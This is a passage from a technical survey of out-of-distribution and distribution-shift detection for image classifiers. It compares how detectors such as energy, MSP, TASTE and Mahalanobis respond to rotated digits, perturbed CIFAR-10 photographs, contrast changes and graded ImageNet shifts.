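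The theory also assumes a twice-differentiable classifier and a density ratio q/p that exists wherever test images occur. A photograph with black corners may lie where p is practically zero, which makes the ratio enormous. ReLU networks have kinks, and their second derivatives are zero everywhere else. For f(x) = ReLU(x) and a standard normal p, ignoring the kink gives an average response of −0.399 instead of zero. Subtracting the training average corrects this error on unshifted data, but not necessarily on shifted data. The softmax adds some curvature, though omitting the Laplacian lowered TASTE's overall AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.630 to 0.625. Kozyra and Reinert also applied the method to moved and rotated digits and to altered photographs.

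### One score cannot identify the kind of shift

In a bias-free ReLU network, halving an image's contrast halves its logits, for example from (4, 1, 0) to (2, 0.5, 0). An unchanged image from an unknown class could also have logits (2, 0.5, 0). MSP would then give both images the same score, as would energy, even though a detector that accepts known classes should pass the low-contrast image and reject the unknown-class image.

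Jaziri and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. Suppose different training images can share the same score, over some range of scores that occurs with positive probability. The images at each of those scores can then be split into two groups. Moving a little probability from one group to the other changes the distribution of images but not the distribution of scores. Different reweightings produce at least two new image distributions with the same score distribution as the training images. The result extends an earlier proof that every such score fails to detect some shift.

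Strictly, this theorem describes undetected shifts, but its construction also covers detectable ones because it can start from an already shifted distribution and produce another with identical scores. The theorem does not show that natural shifts behave this way, so the experiments matter more for practice. Jaziri and colleagues compared several kinds of unfamiliar image using detectors trained on CIFAR-10, including energy and the Mahalanobis distance. Each kind scored differently from ordinary images, and AUROC was high. But the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily, and both clustering and a trained classifier were much worse at identifying the kind of shift than the detectors were at detecting that one had occurred. Flipped CIFAR-10 images tended to score closer to ordinary images than butterflies or handwritten digits did, but the overlap made this tendency unreliable for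 individual images.

Combining scores can provide information that no single score has. In a bias-free ReLU network, for example, a contrast change alters the energy but not the nearest-neighbour distance. Jaziri and colleagues classify the type of shift by combining several similarity measures taken at successive stages of a diffusion model's denoising process. Adding measures reduces the number of images that share the same values, but the reweighting argument still applies wherever different images share them.

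## Rotating and translating digits step by step

Some of the most finely stepped measurements of how classifiers respond to rotation use MNIST, a dataset of 28-pixel-wide images of handwritten digits. In a typical experiment, researchers train a classifier on upright digits, rotate the whole test set through a series of angles, and record the average confidence or entropy at each angle. Entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero when the classifier puts all its probability on one class and 2.30 when it spreads the probability evenly over ten, so researchers treat high entropy as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

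### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained LeNet, a small convolutional network dating from the 1990s, on upright digits and tested it on digits rotated or shifted sideways by increasing amounts. They compared seven ways of producing class probabilities:

- the softmax output of a plain network
- temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant fitted on held-out upright digits
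- dropout, which averages 300 predictions while switching off a random selection of units each time
- an ensemble of ten separately trained networks
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), which learns a probability distribution for each weight and averages 300 predictions from randomly drawn weights
- versions of dropout and SVI that randomise only the last layer

All seven lost accuracy at much the same rate as the shift grew. They differed in how much probability they put on wrong answers, which affects the Brier score. For an image whose true class is y, this score is

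BS = (1/10) Σᵢ (pᵢ − 1[i = y])²

where 1[i = y] equals 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. A classifier that is certain and right scores 0, one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.09, and one that is certain and wrong scores 0.2. Two methods with the same accuracy can therefore have very different Brier scores.

SVI was the least accurate method on upright digits but had by far the best Brier score under strong shifts. It was less confident overall, and its confident predictions were correct more often than those of the other methods. Temperature scaling was well calibrated on upright digits, but under shift nearly every method except the plain network had a better Brier score than it did. The scaling constant is fitted on upright digits, which the network almost always gets right, so it contains no information about the angles at which the network usually fails.

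Ovadia and colleagues warn that the order of the methods on MNIST does not reflect their order on other datasets. Ensembles did best on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs, and SVI was difficult to get working on ImageNet. However, later experiments with different models found similar curves for the response to rotation.

### From a slight tilt to a half turn

In *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2020) reanalysed the same predictions at 15° intervals up to 180°. For each digit, they took the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. Coverage is the share of these sets that contain the true digit, and width is the average number of classes in a set. Width can be computed without labels, so it can serve as an OOD score.

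At 15°, all seven methods still had at least 95% coverage. SVI's average set width rose from 1.55 to more than 2, but the other six methods' sets hardly widened, so their width would have given a detector little sign of the rotation. That is appropriate for a detector meant to accept known classes or catch errors, but not for one meant to notice that a camera has slipped.

Coverage fell for every method at larger angles. The table gives averages over all the rotations and all the sideways shifts Kompa and colleagues examined. Coverage on unshifted digits was above 99.7% throughout.

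| Method | Width, upright | Coverage, rotated | Width, rotated | Coverage, translated | Width, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.03 | 47.2% | 1.75 | 48.0% | 1.80 |
| Temperature scaling | 1.06 | 52.4% | 2.27 | 53.8% | 2.35 |
| Ensemble | 1.04 | 51.6% | 2.09 | 54.2% | 2.33 |
| Dropout | 1.06 | 55.2% | 2.33 | 53.3% | 2.35 |
| Last-layer dropout | 1.06 | 55.2% | 2.32 | 53.9% | 2.37 |
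| Last-layer SVI | 1.06 | 57.5% | 2.63 | 53.5% | 2.33 |
| SVI | 1.55 | 71.5% | 4.85 | 75.4% | 5.68 |

SVI's higher coverage comes mostly from its larger sets. Adding about three random classes to each of the plain network's sets would raise its coverage under rotation from 47% to roughly 67%, not far below SVI's 71.5%. SVI's sets triple in width under rotation, while the plain network's grow by only 70%, and this difference is more useful for detection than the difference in coverage.

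In the steep middle of the range, accuracy collapses much faster than confidence. Vogt, Buehler and Schutera (2023), in *Defensive Perception*, turned digits anticlockwise in 5° steps up to 90°. The classifier's performance fell by more than 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%. As an alternative to confidence, they ran each digit through the network 20 times with random dropout and counted how many runs voted for each class. If v_c is the share of votes for class c, their uncertainty score is

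u = 1 − exp(v_max) / Σ exp(v_c)

where the sum covers only classes with at least one vote. The score is 0 when all 20 runs agree and 0.5 when they split evenly between two classes. A single dissenting vote already raises it to 0.29.

The vote count had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the classifier's error, compared with about 0.84 for confidence. Confidence was therefore the worse guide, but by less than the 14% figure suggests. A detector's threshold depends on the scale of its score, so a small drop in confidence can be enough to detect a shift if confidence varies even less across upright digits.

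Kompa and colleagues found that after about 120°, coverage rose again and the prediction sets became narrower. In *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021) tested every 10° around the full circle and also saw accuracy rise near 180°, after falling below 20% at other angles. They attribute the rise to 0, 1 and 8, which look much the same upside down. These three digits make up 31% of the MNIST test set.

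Another 20% of the test set consists of 6s and 9s, which turn into each other at 180°. Meronen and colleagues also measured the negative logarithm of the probability each model gave to the original label. For their better models, this loss hardly improved at 180° even though accuracy did, and they suspect the 6s and 9s are responsible. An image whose original label gets a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, twice the loss from spreading probability evenly over ten classes, so a modest share of confident errors can keep the average high.

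As Meronen and colleagues point out, even a correctly calibrated model cannot avoid these errors, because the half turn has in effect changed the label. A detector that scores the inverted 6 as familiar is working correctly. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) includes a rotation sweep of the digit 6 and predicts that uncertainty should rise as the digit turns, then return towards its initial level near 180°. Beyond 90°, the rotation angle is therefore a poor measure of how unfamiliar a digit looks, and a good detector's average score need not keep rising.

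### When uncertainty should start to rise

Several groups have tried to make uncertainty follow accuracy more closely. Meronen and colleagues compared ReLU with other activation functions, including sine waves, chosen to make the network return to high uncertainty away from its training data. All the models had similar accuracy at each angle, but the ReLU network was overconfident. The alternatives were less overconfident, but their mean confidence never fell below about 0.55, even though accuracy dropped below 0.2.

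These models also averaged predictions over 30 plausible sets of weights. When Meronen and colleagues used a single set instead, the curves were almost identical, apart from slightly higher confidence at 90° and 270°. The improvement therefore came mainly from the activation function.

In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola, Braun and colleagues (2023) studied probabilistic circuits, which compute exact probabilities by combining simple distributions through sums and products. They expected dropout to make these circuits less overconfident, and they derived formulas that give its effect in one pass instead of many random ones. On digits rotated in 5° steps up to 90°, the entropy of the circuit with dropout started rising at smaller angles and reached higher values than that of the ordinary circuit. The two had the same accuracy.

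Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, take a third approach. They start from an assumption about the function the network computes, such as how smooth it is. Bayesian networks usually start from an assumption about the weights, whose effect on predictions is hard to foresee. Cinquin and Bamler plotted mean entropy against rotation angle for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. Their method's entropy was low at small angles and rose as the images were rotated further. Several competing methods were already uncertain at small angles, which they regard as underconfidence.

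Ventola and colleagues treat an early rise in entropy as a success, while Cinquin and Bamler treat high entropy at small angles as a fault. Both judgements can be reasonable. An early rise helps reveal that the images have changed, but it does not help catch errors while the classifier still gets nearly every digit right. The two circuits in Ventola and colleagues' experiment made the same number of errors, so the extra entropy did not reflect extra mistakes. It may have corrected overconfidence at large angles and still caused needless alarms at small ones.

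Settling this requires measuring accuracy and uncertainty at closely spaced small angles. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) compares the accuracy of four models on rotated digits: an ordinary convolutional network, a Bayesian network, an ensemble and a random-set network, which can assign belief to sets of classes as well as single classes. It draws the angles at random from bands 60° wide. The band from 0° to 60° mixes rotations that hardly affect a classifier with others at which it often fails, so the comparison cannot show the angle at which the models start to fail.

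### Translating a whole digit or a split one

The sideways shifts in the 2019 benchmark are cyclic, so pixels pushed off one edge of the frame reappear at the opposite edge. MNIST digits occupy roughly the central 20 of the 28 pixels, so a shift of up to about four pixels usually moves a digit intact. Larger shifts split the digit, and at 14 pixels it is cut down the middle, with its halves on opposite sides of the frame. Beyond that, the digit starts to come back together, because a shift of 20 pixels to the right is the same as one of 8 pixels to the left.

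Kompa and colleagues tested these shifts every two pixels. The width of SVI's sets had a correlation of 0.9 with the severity of the shift, and uncertainty was greatest near 14 pixels. The translation results in the table therefore reflect both a change of position and the destruction of the digit's shape, so they are weak evidence of how a detector would respond to an intact digit in an unusual place.

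Kozyra and Reinert avoided the problem when they tested TASTE, their method for detecting shifts to which the classifier is sensitive. Before training and testing, they padded every image with black pixels from 28 × 28 to 64 × 64, which leaves an 18-pixel margin on each side of the original. They then moved the digits in random directions by increasing distances. Accuracy stayed nearly constant, and the average TASTE score stayed near zero.

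Rotation had a different effect. Kozyra and Reinert turned the digits from −90° to 72° in steps of 18°. The average TASTE score rose with the size of the angle as accuracy fell, as expected from its theory. Scores based on image likelihood did not separate the harmless translations from the harmful rotations.

The network also helps to explain the flat response to translation. Kozyra and Reinert's classifier averages its features over all positions before the final layers, so it has the approximate translation invariance described earlier. LeNet passes its features to fully connected layers, which respond differently to the same stroke in different places. The two translation experiments therefore differ both in the classifier and in whether the digit stays whole, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes.

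The steps of 18° are too coarse to show what happens under mild rotation, since all seven methods in the older benchmark kept 95% coverage at 15°. The range also ends at 90°, before the recovery that other sweeps found, so the TASTE score, which rises steadily over this range, might still fall closer to 180°.

The padding and empty corners blend into the digits' black background, so a new border cannot explain a rising score in these experiments. The rise could come from the digit's orientation or the slight blur from interpolation. A detector that responds weakly to a tilted digit may still respond strongly to a tilted photograph, where the border can be visible.

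### Averages over a test set and decisions about one digit

Each point on these curves is an average over a whole test set, normally 10,000 digits. For TASTE, it is the mean of the signed scores, so positive and negative responses can cancel. Averaging can reveal a shift that is almost undetectable in any single image. Suppose a small rotation raises the mean score by a twentieth of a standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged. The average of 10,000 digits then moves by five standard errors, which is clear on a plot. But a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate on upright digits would flag only 5.5% of the rotated ones, and its AUROC would be 0.51. Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that guarantees about a whole population do not ensure reliable detection of individual images.

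An average can also hide large differences between images. The mean confidence is 0.55 if every digit has a confidence of 0.55, but also if half of them have 0.99 and the other half 0.11. In the second case, a threshold would accept half the digits, even if their predictions were wrong.

Examples of individual digits show that confident errors do occur. *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020) tests LeNet on a 1 rotated by different amounts. A slight rotation lowered the network's top probability from 99% to 74%, but at 90° it classified the digit as a 7 with 99% confidence. An MSP detector with its threshold at 90% confidence would have flagged the slightly rotated digit and accepted the misclassified one. The paper's method rated the digit at 90° as highly uncertain, between a 7 and a 4.

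*Epistemic Deep Learning* gives similar examples. An ordinary convolutional network classified a rotated 9 as a 5 with 98.8% confidence and a rotated 1 as a 2 with 100% confidence. The random-set network classified the 9 correctly, with 69.9% confidence. These examples show that a large rotation does not always produce low confidence, but because the digits were hand-picked, they do not show how often such errors happen or how often the random-set network avoids them.

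A more informative test ranks individual digits by uncertainty and checks whether the classifier is right more often on the more certain ones. This measures how well an uncertainty score picks out errors, which a curve of averages cannot do. If a score does this well, accuracy should be high among the most certain digits and decline as less certain ones are added. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) applies the test to 10,000 digits, each rotated by a random angle between 30° and 45°. It compares a new score based on the network's internal features with the top probability, entropy, an ensemble and another feature-based method. Many of the rotated digits still resembled training images, so a score that treated all of them as unfamiliar would have done badly.

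The same paper also tests the separation of digits from the house numbers in SVHN. Plain entropy worked well when the digits were upright, but the paper describes the task as more challenging when they were rotated. If rotation raises the digits' scores towards those of out-of-distribution images, any threshold low enough to reject the house numbers will also reject some of the rotated digits.

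## Benchmarks of rotation, shear and translation on photographs

When software rotates, shears or translates a photograph, it leaves empty areas at the edges and crops some of the content, problems that digits on a black background mostly avoid. A camera that slips out of position leaves no empty areas, because new scenery comes into view. In the best-known benchmark of this kind, these side effects are hard to separate from the change in geometry.

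### The CIFAR-10-P comparison

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced CIFAR-10-P, a collection of altered CIFAR-10 photographs, in 2019 to test whether a classifier's predictions stay stable under small changes. Each sequence contains frames of one photograph in which a perturbation changes gradually. The geometric perturbations are rotation, shear, translation, scaling and tilt, a slight three-dimensional change of viewpoint. Other sequences change the brightness or add noise, blur or snow.

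Kozyra and Reinert used CIFAR-10-P to compare TASTE with established detectors. Their classifier was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for five epochs. Neither the classifier nor TASTE's diffusion model was trained on perturbed images. Each detector had to separate perturbed photographs from clean ones, which matches the goal of flagging every change.

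The table gives AUROC followed by FPR95. The last column is the average over five unfamiliar datasets, one of house numbers, one of textures and three of scenes.

| Detector | Rotate | Shear | Translate | Tilt | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.735 / 84.6% | 0.700 / 86.2% | 0.688 / 87.9% | 0.570 / 93.6% | 0.852 / 66.8% |
| MSP | 0.701 / 87.9% | 0.664 / 89.7% | 0.652 / 90.2% | 0.556 / 93.8% | 0.803 / 78.8% |
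| Nearest neighbours | 0.684 / 89.2% | 0.651 / 89.7% | 0.639 / 91.5% | 0.543 / 94.7% | 0.829 / 70.2% |
| TASTE | 0.682 / 73.1% | 0.650 / 81.5% | 0.632 / 78.6% | 0.557 / 89.5% | 0.765 / 56.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.611 / 94.8% | 0.588 / 93.8% | 0.576 / 95.9% | 0.506 / 96.3% | 0.819 / 72.0% |
| ODIN | 0.598 / 91.8% | 0.572 / 92.1% | 0.630 / 92.2% | 0.533 / 92.9% | 0.764 / 77.6% |

Energy has the highest AUROC for all four perturbations, but nearest neighbours come first under scaling, where all six detectors fall between 0.624 and 0.648. Tilt is close to undetectable for all of them. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the AUROCs that Kozyra and Reinert average over all their test sets have an uncertainty of about 0.008. Nearest neighbours and TASTE, for example, differ by only 0.002 on rotation.

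Each entry in the table combines all the frames of one perturbation type, so it does not show how detection changes with the angle, shear factor or number of pixels shifted. A pooled AUROC is the average of the AUROCs at the individual magnitudes, weighted by the number of frames at each. Energy's 0.735 on rotation could mean 0.735 at every angle, or a steady rise from 0.50 at the smallest angle to 0.97 at the largest. In the second case, Energy would detect the smallest rotations no better than chance. The table also omits the classifier's accuracy on the perturbed frames, so readers cannot tell which perturbations are mild.

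Averaging over types of perturbation hides even more variation. Energy averages 0.611 over all 11 CIFAR-10-P perturbations, but it scores 0.735 on rotation and 0.511 on Gaussian noise. The paper gives only this average for some detectors, including ReAct, which trims unusually large features and scores 0.518, and ASH, which removes most of the features before computing the logits and scores 0.612.

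### Why AUROC and FPR95 disagree

TASTE has the lowest FPR95 in every column of the table but never the highest AUROC. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, its rotation AUROC of 0.682 would imply an FPR95 of about 84%, but the measured value is 73.1%. Energy's measured FPR95 is instead higher than its AUROC of 0.735 would imply, at 84.6% rather than about 78%. The shapes of the score distributions must therefore differ. The same pattern appears on the unfamiliar datasets, so it probably reflects how TASTE distributes its scores in general rather than something specific to rotation.

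Kozyra and Reinert do not specify which images count as positives in their FPR95 values, but under either reading TASTE and energy are both poor at flagging individual images. If the clean photographs are the positives, TASTE detects 26.9% of rotated photographs and energy detects 15.4%, at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones. If the rotated photographs are the positives, catching 95% of them means also flagging 73.1% of clean photographs with TASTE and 84.6% with energy.

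On rotation, the Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.611, modestly better than chance, but its FPR95 of 94.8% is almost exactly the 95% expected of a detector that scores images at random.

All six detectors separate the unfamiliar datasets from CIFAR-10 better than they separate rotated photographs from clean ones. Their ranking also differs between the two tasks, with Mahalanobis fifth on rotation but third on unfamiliar datasets. Its AUROC is 0.208 higher on the unfamiliar datasets than on rotation, the largest gap of the six, while energy's gap is 0.117. Scores also vary among the unfamiliar datasets. ODIN reaches 0.922 on house numbers but only 0.682 on one of the scene collections.

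### Why detectors notice translated photographs

On photographs, translation produced AUROCs between 0.576 and 0.688. In Kozyra and Reinert's experiment on padded digits, the average TASTE score stayed near zero however far the digits moved. This difference is probably not due to comparing an AUROC with a test-set average. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, TASTE's AUROC of 0.632 corresponds to a rise of almost half a standard deviation, which would be obvious in an average over thousands of images.

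The MSP and energy scores both changed under translation, so the logits must have changed too. The approximate translation invariance of convolutional networks therefore broke down somewhere.

Borders are one possible cause. Unlike the padded digits, CIFAR-10 photographs have no blank margin, so translation cuts off part of the picture and leaves a strip that the software must fill. Either the filled strip or the loss of part of the object could alter the logits.

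The two classifiers also differ in how many times they halve the width of their feature maps. The digit classifier does so twice, then averages over a 16 × 16 grid of positions. A standard ResNet-18 does so five times, which reduces a 32-pixel image at its original size to a single position, so the final averaging has no effect. Enlarging the image first leaves more positions to average over.

Both explanations are conjectures, because the comparison controls for neither. One test would be to pad the photographs before training and testing, as with the digits, and keep the rest of the ResNet-18 set-up unchanged. If translation then became undetectable, the border or the lost content would be the likely cause; otherwise, the network itself would be more likely.

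CIFAR-10-C, a companion dataset of corrupted photographs, includes upright images with Gaussian blur, on which energy reached an AUROC of 0.614 and ODIN 0.646. Energy's AUROC was higher for rotation than for blur, while ODIN's was lower. This suggests that interpolation blur is not the main reason energy detects rotation. The comparison is not a matched control, though, because CIFAR-10-C pools five strengths of blur, none chosen to match the blur that rotation causes.

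Kozyra and Reinert also tested a version of TASTE that uses only the size of the estimated gradient of the image density, without the classifier. Its average AUROC on CIFAR-10-P was 0.579, close to the full method's 0.595, but on unfamiliar datasets it fell to 0.445, below chance. Low-level image properties alone therefore carry much of the information that reveals a perturbed photograph. The CIFAR-10-P average includes noise and snow as well as geometric changes, so it does not measure how much of the response to rotation or translation comes from these properties.

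### Grading a shift instead of pooling it

Measuring how a detector's response grows with the size of a change requires test images sorted by that size. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built such a benchmark for changes in style and appearance. They used CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as comparable lists of numbers. They trained on pairs of captions to split each list into two halves, one mostly describing the object and the other mostly describing how the image looks. They then measured each test image's distance to its near neighbours in ImageNet, separately in each half, to assign it a semantic level and a covariate level from 1 to 8.

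The test images come from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection with many more categories, and the classifier is a ResNet-50. Two measures summarise how AUROC changes with the level. If aᵢ is the AUROC in percentage points at level i, and ā is the average over the eight levels, then

correlation = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(i − 4.5) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(i − 4.5)²)

sensitivity = |Σ(aᵢ − ā)(i − 4.5)| / Σ(i − 4.5)²

Correlation gives the direction of the trend and how closely it follows a straight line. Sensitivity is the slope of that line, in percentage points per level. Both measures are needed because a detector whose AUROC rises by exactly 0.1 points at each level has a correlation of 1 but a negligible sensitivity of 0.1.

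The next table combines the two by giving the slope with its sign. The last column comes from a second test set, which Long and colleagues generated with an image model in 51 styles, from realistic photographs to paper cut-outs.

| Detector | Semantic slope, ImageNet-21K | Covariate slope, ImageNet-21K | Covariate slope, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | +5.59 | −1.95 | +0.23 |
| ODIN | +5.26 | −0.46 | +0.72 |
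| Mahalanobis | +3.50 | −1.98 | +2.91 |
| Nearest neighbours | +6.64 | −2.18 | +1.71 |

Semantic shift has a larger effect than changes in appearance on ImageNet-21K. From level 1 to level 8, the fitted AUROC of the nearest-neighbour detector rises by about 46 points as the classes become less familiar, and falls by about 15 points as the appearance becomes less familiar. Long and colleagues suggest that moderate changes in appearance interfere with the features that would reveal a new class. In the generated images, the style can be so extreme that it looks unfamiliar itself, which would explain why the slopes turn positive.

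The negative slopes may understate the interference because the data are uneven. ImageNet-21K contains only 33 images that combine the highest covariate level with one of the three lowest semantic levels, and Long and colleagues omit subsets that are too small. The highest covariate levels therefore contain mostly easy cases, with classes very different from the training classes. This imbalance should raise AUROC as the covariate level increases.

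None of these levels isolates a geometric change. At every level, the class also differs to some degree from the training classes, so the benchmark measures how appearance affects the detection of new classes, not how often a detector flags a familiar object. Its main lesson for testing rotation is that a pooled figure can hide a response that changes direction as the shift grows.

### Near and far shifts on ImageNet

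Two studies from 2026 measure how well existing methods detect a change in appearance when the classes stay the same. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) compared 14 detectors that work on an already trained model, here the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They classify shifts as near or far by their images' distance from ImageNet in the model's feature space. The near shifts are ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure, and GenImage, which contains artificially generated versions of ImageNet classes. The far shifts are ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renditions, and ImageNet-C, which adds corruptions such as noise, blur and weather.

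On the near shifts, most detectors were close to chance, with AUROCs of roughly 0.54 to 0.59 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.50 to 0.61 on GenImage. On ImageNet-C, most reached about 0.74 to 0.76. Scores on ImageNet-R varied more widely, from 0.64 to 0.87.

Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested 21 detectors on three of the same datasets with a ResNet-50. None exceeded 0.59 on ImageNet-V2, so the weakness on this near shift is not peculiar to transformers. The larger shifts gave quite different results for the two models:

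| Detector | ImageNet-V2, ResNet-50 / ViT | ImageNet-R, ResNet-50 / ViT | ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 / ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.81 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Energy | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.88 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.70 / 0.86 | 0.69 / 0.75 |

None of these datasets isolates rotation, shear or translation, and the ImageNet-C figures combine results across corruption types and strengths. Kozyra and Reinert's ImageNet experiments cover adversarial images and unfamiliar datasets but no geometric perturbations.

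Near and far shifts differ mostly in the kind of change, rather than its severity. Gabetni and colleagues measured the cosine distance between the average features of ImageNet and those of each shifted set. In a middle layer of the transformer, the distance was 0.0041 for ImageNet-V2 and 0.0710 for ImageNet-C at its weakest setting, 17 times as large. Raising the corruption to its strongest setting increased the distance only to 0.0735. The difference between near and far shifts therefore does not show that detectors would miss a small amount of a change that they catch in larger amounts, although the small-angle theory gives a separate reason to expect that for rotation.

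A change in appearance can also make images look more familiar to a detector. Mondal and colleagues tested images of ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN. On these images, the energy detector had an AUROC of 0.42, nearest neighbours 0.38 and Mahalanobis 0.33, all below chance.

A model's features can contain information about a shift even when detectors score near chance. Gabetni and colleagues also developed a method that learns from known ordinary images and an unlabelled pool, half of which was shifted in the main experiment. It reached an AUROC of 0.979 on the near shifts. Its average over all shifts was 0.982 with features from a middle layer and 0.970 with features from a late one, so the late features still contained information about the shift. The advantage came largely from having examples of the shift, and examples of one shift can help little with another. After learning from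 ImageNet-C, the method scored only 0.628 on ImageNet-V2.

### The ranking depends on the classifier

Energy beats Mahalanobis on ImageNet-R by 17 points with the ResNet-50 and loses to it by 13 with the transformer. The size of this reversal is uncertain, partly because the results come from separate studies. Gabetni and colleagues also report identical values for energy and two other detectors on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, which may be an error in their table. But Mahalanobis's own score rises from 0.70 to 0.86 between the two models, so the representation clearly affects its performance.

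Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, studied this dependence with 22 scores and several training methods. They sorted unfamiliar datasets into near, mid and far groups by distance from the training data. These groups contain no transformed images. With VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, the energy and largest-logit scores did best on the near datasets, while scores based on the arrangement of the features became more competitive as the datasets grew more distant. With fine-tuned vision transformers, the leading scores often measured how much of an image's feature vector is lost when only the main directions of the training features are kept.

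The researchers relate these differences to neural collapse, the tendency in a trained network for each class's features to cluster tightly around their mean and for those means to align with the weights of the last layer. On their measure of misalignment, where lower values mean stronger collapse, VGG-13 averaged between 0.03 and 0.13 depending on the dataset, and the transformers between 0.85 and 1.27. Models with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar detector rankings.

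The CIFAR-10-P results come from a single ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet and briefly fine-tuned, so energy's lead on rotation, shear and translation might not hold for a network trained from scratch or for a transformer. The energy score's AUROC on unfamiliar datasets varies even between networks of the same design. Kozyra and Reinert obtained 0.852, while Mondal and colleagues obtained 0.912 with a different CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, although the two sets of datasets only partly overlap.

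Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detectors would work well on a new model from eight measurements of neural collapse, without testing the new model on unfamiliar images. They fitted a predictor to VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist detectors for each ResNet-18. The performance gap between the best shortlisted detector and the best available one was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for the strongest fixed choice. But on fine-tuned transformers and a set of 47 ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. For those models, testing the candidates on rotated images with the classifier that will be used is a safer way to choose a detector for rotation.

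## Experiments on contrast, colour and inversion

In theory, multiplying an image's contrast by *a* multiplies every logit by *a* in a ReLU network without bias terms. There is no such exact prediction for rotation or translation. Benchmark results show how closely ordinary networks follow the contrast prediction.

### Lower contrast and classifier-based scores

Kozyra and Reinert ran the ResNet-18 and detectors from their rotation comparison on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 photographs altered by 19 corruptions at five severity levels each. The table gives AUROC for four corruptions that act mainly on pixel values, without breaking the results down by severity.

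| Detector | Contrast | Fog | Saturation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.802 | 0.688 | 0.526 | 0.493 |
| Energy | 0.721 | 0.636 | 0.589 | 0.539 |
| MSP | 0.695 | 0.622 | 0.567 | 0.532 |
| TASTE | 0.685 | 0.647 | 0.560 | 0.537 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.665 | 0.611 | 0.592 | 0.543 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.584 | 0.535 | 0.583 | 0.536 |

ODIN's AUROC of 0.802 on contrast was the highest that any of the six detectors reached on any of the 19 corruptions. Its FPR95 was still 59.6%, too high to flag single images reliably. All six could barely detect brightness changes, and they did about as poorly on the gradual brightness changes in CIFAR-10-P, with AUROCs between 0.499 and 0.558.

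The contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C lowers contrast, so the scaling rule predicts that the images will score as less familiar under MSP and usually under energy. They did under both. The rule may also explain why ODIN does better than MSP. At a high temperature, ODIN's score depends on the gap between the largest logit and the average logit, which shrinks in exact proportion to the contrast. MSP depends heavily on the class with the second-largest logit, which varies from image to image for reasons unrelated to contrast.

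Suppose that one ordinary image has the logits (10, 9, 0, …, 0) over ten classes, another has (10, 0, …, 0), and halving the second image's contrast changes its logits to (5, 0, …, 0). The faded image's top probability is then 0.943, still above the first image's 0.731, so MSP ranks the faded image as more familiar. A score based on the gap between the largest and average logits gives the opposite ranking, because the gap is 4.5 for the faded image and 8.1 for the first image.

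Energy would also rank the two images in this example correctly, so the example does not explain ODIN's lead over energy. ODIN slightly changes the pixels before scoring the image, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this change from that of temperature scaling. ODIN may also respond to weak detail in general, since its AUROC was above chance on every kind of blur but only 0.440 on Gaussian noise, which adds detail.

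Under the simple rule, a nearest-neighbour distance that depends only on the direction of the features should not respond to contrast, but its AUROC was 0.665. This is probably because the batch normalisation in a standard ResNet-18 lets the features change direction as contrast falls. Mahalanobis had the weakest response, which fits the prediction that shorter feature vectors make an image score as more familiar. The shortening may have partly offset the effect of the change in direction, but the experiment did not measure feature length.

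None of these results covers an increase in contrast. Under the scaling rule, a photograph with exaggerated contrast should score as more in-distribution with MSP, and usually with energy, until pixels clip at black or white. A detector with an AUROC of 0.7 or 0.8 on faded images might therefore perform below chance on high-contrast ones.

It is also unclear whether the alarms are useful, because Kozyra and Reinert do not report the classifier's accuracy on each corruption. Readers cannot tell how many of the flagged low-contrast photographs the classifier labelled correctly.

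### Why greyer images can look more probable

Generative models tend to assign images a higher likelihood when contrast is lowered, when they should assign a lower one. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own test images, and they looked for the cause in the two terms of the flow's formula. The density of the transformed image was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term, which accounts for stretching and squeezing, was higher for them by a larger margin.

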